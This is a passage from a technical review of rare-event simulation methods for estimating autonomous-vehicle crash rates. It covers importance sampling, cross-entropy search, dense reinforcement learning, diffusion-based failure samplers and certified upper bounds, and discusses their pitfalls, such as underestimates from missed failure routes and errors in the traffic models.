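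Plain simulation needed 5,900 lane changes to estimate how often the two cars came too close, at the required precision of 20% with 80% confidence. A sampler found by the cross-entropy method needed 364, a 16-fold saving. The paper's headline figure for the same test is 2,770 because it compares miles, and a car has to drive 7.6 miles on average to meet one such lane change. Skipping that uneventful driving accounts for a factor of about 170, which plain simulation of lane changes would also save. The 364 runs also appear to leave out the search for the sampler, which took ten rounds of 100 lane changes.

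Importance sampling reduced the miles needed by a factor of 11,700 for crashes and 18,600 for moderate to fatal injuries. Zhao and colleagues explain that the method generally helps more when the event is rarer. This makes sense because the number of samples needed grows in proportion to 1/p with plain sampling, where p is the event's probability, but much more slowly with a good importance sampler.

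O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, tested whole driving systems, including one that steered from rendered camera images. They simulated six vehicles on 2 kilometres of a Californian highway. Neural networks that imitate drivers in the NGSIM highway dataset controlled five of the vehicles. Each run varied the vehicles' starting positions, angles and speeds, as well as 404 parameters of the network that drove the other cars. The event of interest was a time to collision below a threshold such as 0.14 seconds.

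The cross-entropy search learned to favor scenarios in which other vehicles boxed in the tested car and those behind it drove 20% faster. It produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain sampling. The gain is modest partly because the researchers let the sampler shift the average of each of the 404 numbers by no more than 0.01. They set this limit mainly to keep the weights numerically stable, but it also kept the simulated drivers reasonably human.

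### Why weights become unstable in traffic

A run's weight is the product of one factor for each random choice that the sampler changes. Suppose five vehicles each make ten random choices a second for 20 seconds, and the sampler shifts all 1,000 choices by a tenth of a standard deviation. The average squared weight is then e^(1000 × 0.1²), or about 22,000. By a common rule of thumb, a million such runs provide as much information as 45 unweighted ones. If the shift is a fifth of a standard deviation, the average squared weight is e⁴⁰, and a million runs provide less information than one unweighted run. The estimate is then usually far too low, but occasionally a single run with an enormous weight makes it far too high.

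The cross-entropy method has to test each vehicle repeatedly to find its weak points. Feng, Feng and colleagues (2019) argue in *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles, Part I* that this takes impractically many tests when a scenario has many variables. They instead build a library of critical scenarios in advance. A scenario ranks highly if it is common in recorded driving and a stand-in model of the vehicle often fails in it. Testing then draws mostly from the library and uses weights to correct for the uneven sampling. This avoids a new search for each vehicle, but the library may leave out scenarios where the real vehicle fails and the stand-in does not.

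### Dense reinforcement learning

Some of the same researchers found a way to keep the weights under control in traffic with many vehicles, described in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023). The background vehicles behave like recorded drivers nearly all the time, but at critical moments a neural network sets the probability that one nearby vehicle makes a hostile manoeuvre, such as cutting in. All other choices keep their natural probabilities, so each contributes a factor of exactly 1 to the weight.

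The network learns by trial and error which probability to set. For each crash, it gets a penalty equal to the product of two weights, one for the sampler it is learning and one for the fixed sampler that generates the training runs. Crashes with large weights make the estimate noisy, so a smaller penalty means a more precise one.

The curse of rarity also affects this training. The word "dense" refers to the remedy, which is to delete the uncritical moments from the training data and join the critical ones together. The researchers tried this on a simpler task, in which a network controlled eight vehicles and had to make the tested car crash. The deletion removed 99.3% of the time steps. A network trained on the remaining data learned to cause crashes, but an identical network trained on all the data did not.

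The table shows how many tests the method needed to estimate the crash rate within 30% at 90% confidence. Plain sampling needs about 30 crashes to reach that precision.

| Setting | Plain sampling | Dense reinforcement learning | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m per test | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100-fold |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km per test | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940-fold |
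| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370-fold |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000-fold |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000-fold |

The two-lane highway provides the strongest evidence, because Feng and colleagues also ran 234 million plain simulations there. The two methods gave matching overall crash rates, crash types and impact speeds, within the precision of the tests. The hostile traffic raised the crash rate from 1.58 in 10 million tests to 3.2 in 1,000, a factor of about 20,000. The number of tests needed fell by a factor of only about 2,000, because the weights varied so much from crash to crash. The same traffic, without retraining, also gave an accurate estimate for a second driving model.

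On the test tracks, a real Lincoln running open-source software drove among virtual cars. The stated precision implies that at least 25 of the 156 tests ended in a virtual crash. Nobody ran the 25 million plain tests used for comparison, so that figure must come from the estimated crash rate. If the sampler had missed a way for the car to crash, both the estimate and the comparison would be wrong, and the 156 results might not reveal the error.

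### A confident underestimate

Suppose a number X from a standard bell curve describes how assertively a driver merges. The vehicle crashes if X is above 5, because the driver forces a way in, or below −4.5, because the driver stops dead. The true crash probability is about 3.7 in a million, and 92% of it comes from drivers who stop. A sampler centred on 5 has a chance of about 10⁻²¹ per draw of producing a driver who stops. After 570 draws, its estimate will almost certainly be close to 2.9 in 10 million, with a reported error of about 10%, but the true value is 13 times as high.

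Arief and colleagues prove that this happens with high probability in problems of this form. The estimate is still correct on average, because a stopping driver would appear extremely rarely and carry an enormous weight. In a sample of any realistic size, though, every crash comes from the route that the sampler already covers. The results vary little, so the usual check on their spread doesn't reveal the problem. Taking a tenth of the draws from ordinary traffic would cap the weights at 10, but a driver who stops would still appear only once in about 3 million draws.

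The same paper reports this problem in a two-variable test case with two routes to failure, where the researchers could compute the true probability. The cross-entropy method with a single bell curve found only one route and estimated about half the true probability, even though its reported error was mostly under 5%. Multilevel splitting gave estimates 30 to 40% too low. Cross-entropy with two bell curves was accurate, but a developer has to know how many routes there are to choose the right number of curves.

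Driving studies show signs of the same problem. When Feng and colleagues trained their network on traffic it was generating itself, the crash rate rose during training, which looked like progress, but the resulting test underestimated the true rate. Their final method therefore uses a fixed sampler for training. In O'Kelly and colleagues' results, the cross-entropy estimate is lower than the plain one in seven of eight comparisons, twice by about 2.5 standard errors. This is only weak evidence of underestimation because the comparisons overlap, since an encounter below one threshold is also below the next.

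Unlike a single bell curve, a diffusion model can represent several separate groups of failures, so it should miss fewer routes to failure. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) trained diffusion models to generate collisions caused by sensor noise and compared over 1,000 samples in each of four scenarios with failures from plain simulation. In three scenarios, a larger share of the diffusion samples ended in failure than with the cross-entropy method. In one scenario, the samples covered 80% of the known failures. The paper calls this very high coverage and explains that the missing cases involve abnormal steering after a collision.

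Diffusion models can also miss whole routes to failure. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) first trained one model on collisions with vehicles from all four arms of a junction. Collisions with vehicles from the north were much more frequent and dominated the training data, so the model missed failures involving the other arms. The researchers then trained a separate model for each arm. This works when a developer can list the routes in advance, but it doesn't address routes missing from the list.

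To estimate how often the vehicle would crash, a developer needs the weight of each sample, which depends on the probability that the model generates it. Coverage and the share of samples that fail do not provide this estimate. Generating samples with a diffusion model is much easier than computing their probabilities, so for now these models seem better suited to finding failures than to measuring a crash rate.

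### A certified upper bound

To avoid underestimating the crash probability, Arief and colleagues aim for an upper bound instead of an exact value. They assume that if a situation causes a crash, every more extreme version of it does too. For example, if the vehicle avoids a crash when the car ahead brakes at 4 metres per second squared, it should also avoid one when that car brakes at 3.

The method has four steps:

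1. Run some simulations, using any sampler, and record which ones end in a crash.
2. For each safe run, mark every milder situation as safe. Treat everything still unmarked as a crash. Under the assumption, this region contains all the real crashes, including any on routes that the sampler missed.
3. Train a neural network to draw a smoother boundary around the region, and adjust it until no unmarked situation falls on the safe side.
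4. Use optimisation to find the most likely point in each part of the region, and sample around all of these points at once.

The weighted estimate then measures the probability of the whole region, which is an upper bound on the crash probability. Running too few simulations in the first step makes this bound looser but still valid. The final estimate still has sampling error, so the bound holds only at a chosen level of confidence.

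The researchers tested the method on a simulated car that follows another for a minute, while the car ahead changes its acceleration at random every four seconds. Plain sampling produced no crashes in 10,000 runs. The simplest cross-entropy sampler and multilevel splitting gave stable estimates, but lower ones than two more flexible samplers. The researchers infer that these lower estimates were too low, because the flexible samplers found more crashes even though they can also miss some. The true value is unknown, so this test cannot confirm that the upper bound is correct.

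According to the paper, 1,000 runs taking about 400 seconds would be enough to check whether the crash rate is below one in 100 million with an error of about 1%, compared with 3.7 months for plain simulation. The 3.7-month figure must be for a much less precise estimate, because at that crash rate plain simulation would need a trillion runs for an error of 1%, or about 100,000 runs every second for 3.7 months.

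The certificate is valid only if the developer knows the probability distribution of the traffic inputs and its tails fall off quickly. It also relies on the assumption that any scenario milder than a safe one is safe. This is plausible for hard braking, and Arief and colleagues support it with plots of five of the 15 inputs, two at a time. It fails in many encounters where timing matters. A vehicle may hit a pedestrian who walks across the road but miss one who runs or one who dawdles. The runner has left the lane before the vehicle arrives, and the slow pedestrian has not yet reached it. Marking scenarios as safe on this assumption could then hide a crash and invalidate the certificate. Arief and colleagues suggest transforming such problems to satisfy the assumption, but leave this to future work.

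### When the simulated traffic is wrong

All these methods take f(x), the frequency of each situation in ordinary traffic, as given, so any error in f(x) also biases the estimate. In the invented example, a pedestrian steps out in one encounter in a hundred. If simulated pedestrians did so only once in a thousand, the estimated rate of crashes from this cause would be ten times too low, and more runs would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong number. If a crash requires two independent unusual events and the simulator makes each ten times too rare, the estimate is a hundred times too low.

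Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that they agree on average with their simulated natural traffic. They argue that this traffic represents the real world because they built it entirely from recorded driving. That is reasonable for common behaviour, but for extreme behaviour, as with near misses, the result depends on the curve researchers choose to extend the data.

The lane-change study shows how arbitrary the choice of curve can be. Zhao and colleagues found that an exponential and a Pareto curve fitted the inverse time to collision almost equally well, with scores 0.23% apart, and they chose the exponential for simplicity. But a Pareto curve with the same mean and a shape parameter of 0.1 puts about 12 times as much probability beyond ten times the mean as the exponential does. Importance sampling would give a precise crash rate under either curve, but the two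 rates could be far apart.

A developer can test how much the choice of traffic model matters without running new simulations. Since each weight is f(x)/q(x), the developer can put another traffic model in the numerator and recompute the estimate. If the estimated crash rate changes from 1 to 12 in a million when the Pareto curve replaces the exponential, that range describes the uncertainty better than a 10% margin around either number. The calculation is reliable only if the original simulations included the situations that the new model makes more common.

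Researchers usually check realism by comparing simulated driving with recordings. O'Kelly and colleagues rely on an earlier study by Kuefler and colleagues, which compared the same kind of imitation model with the NGSIM highway recordings. It found that the model reproduces drivers' speeds, accelerations, turn rates and times to collision, as well as how often they change lanes, brake hard and collide. Such comparisons can reveal errors in ordinary simulated traffic, but they provide little evidence about behaviour that a short highway recording hardly contains. Errors in the NGSIM measurements may also carry over into the simulated drivers.

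A harder test would put a simulated human driver in place of the autonomous vehicle and compare the crash rate with police records. Feng and colleagues give the average American rate as about 1.9 crashes per million miles. A simulator could match that rate and still produce too many rear-end crashes and too few with pedestrians, so the comparison would have to cover each type of crash separately.

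Using a real vehicle on a test track removes errors in the simulated steering, brakes and tyres, but the other drivers' behaviour is still only as realistic as the traffic model. If their cars are virtual, the test may also miss failures to detect real ones. Feng and colleagues varied only the surrounding vehicles and the road layout, so their crash rates don't account for weather, roadworks and the other hazards behind many of Waymo's recalls.

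Learned world models may remove some of these limits. A world model is a neural network that generates what the vehicle's sensors would record next, depending on what the vehicle does. It could let other road users respond to the vehicle and keep the images believable when the vehicle leaves the recorded path. NVIDIA's tests in AlpaSim did not fully achieve either. Like Park and colleagues' generator, though, a world model learns from recorded driving. Steering it towards rare events makes them appear more often in the simulator, but their real frequency still has to come from another source.

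Simulation is more dependable for comparing two versions of the same software than for estimating the crash rate of either. If simulated pedestrians step into the road ten times too rarely, both versions' crash rates from that scenario will be too low by about the same factor, so their ratio will still be about right. The overall ranking can still be wrong if one version is better with pedestrians, the other is better at merging, and the simulator misrepresents how often each situation occurs relative to the other.
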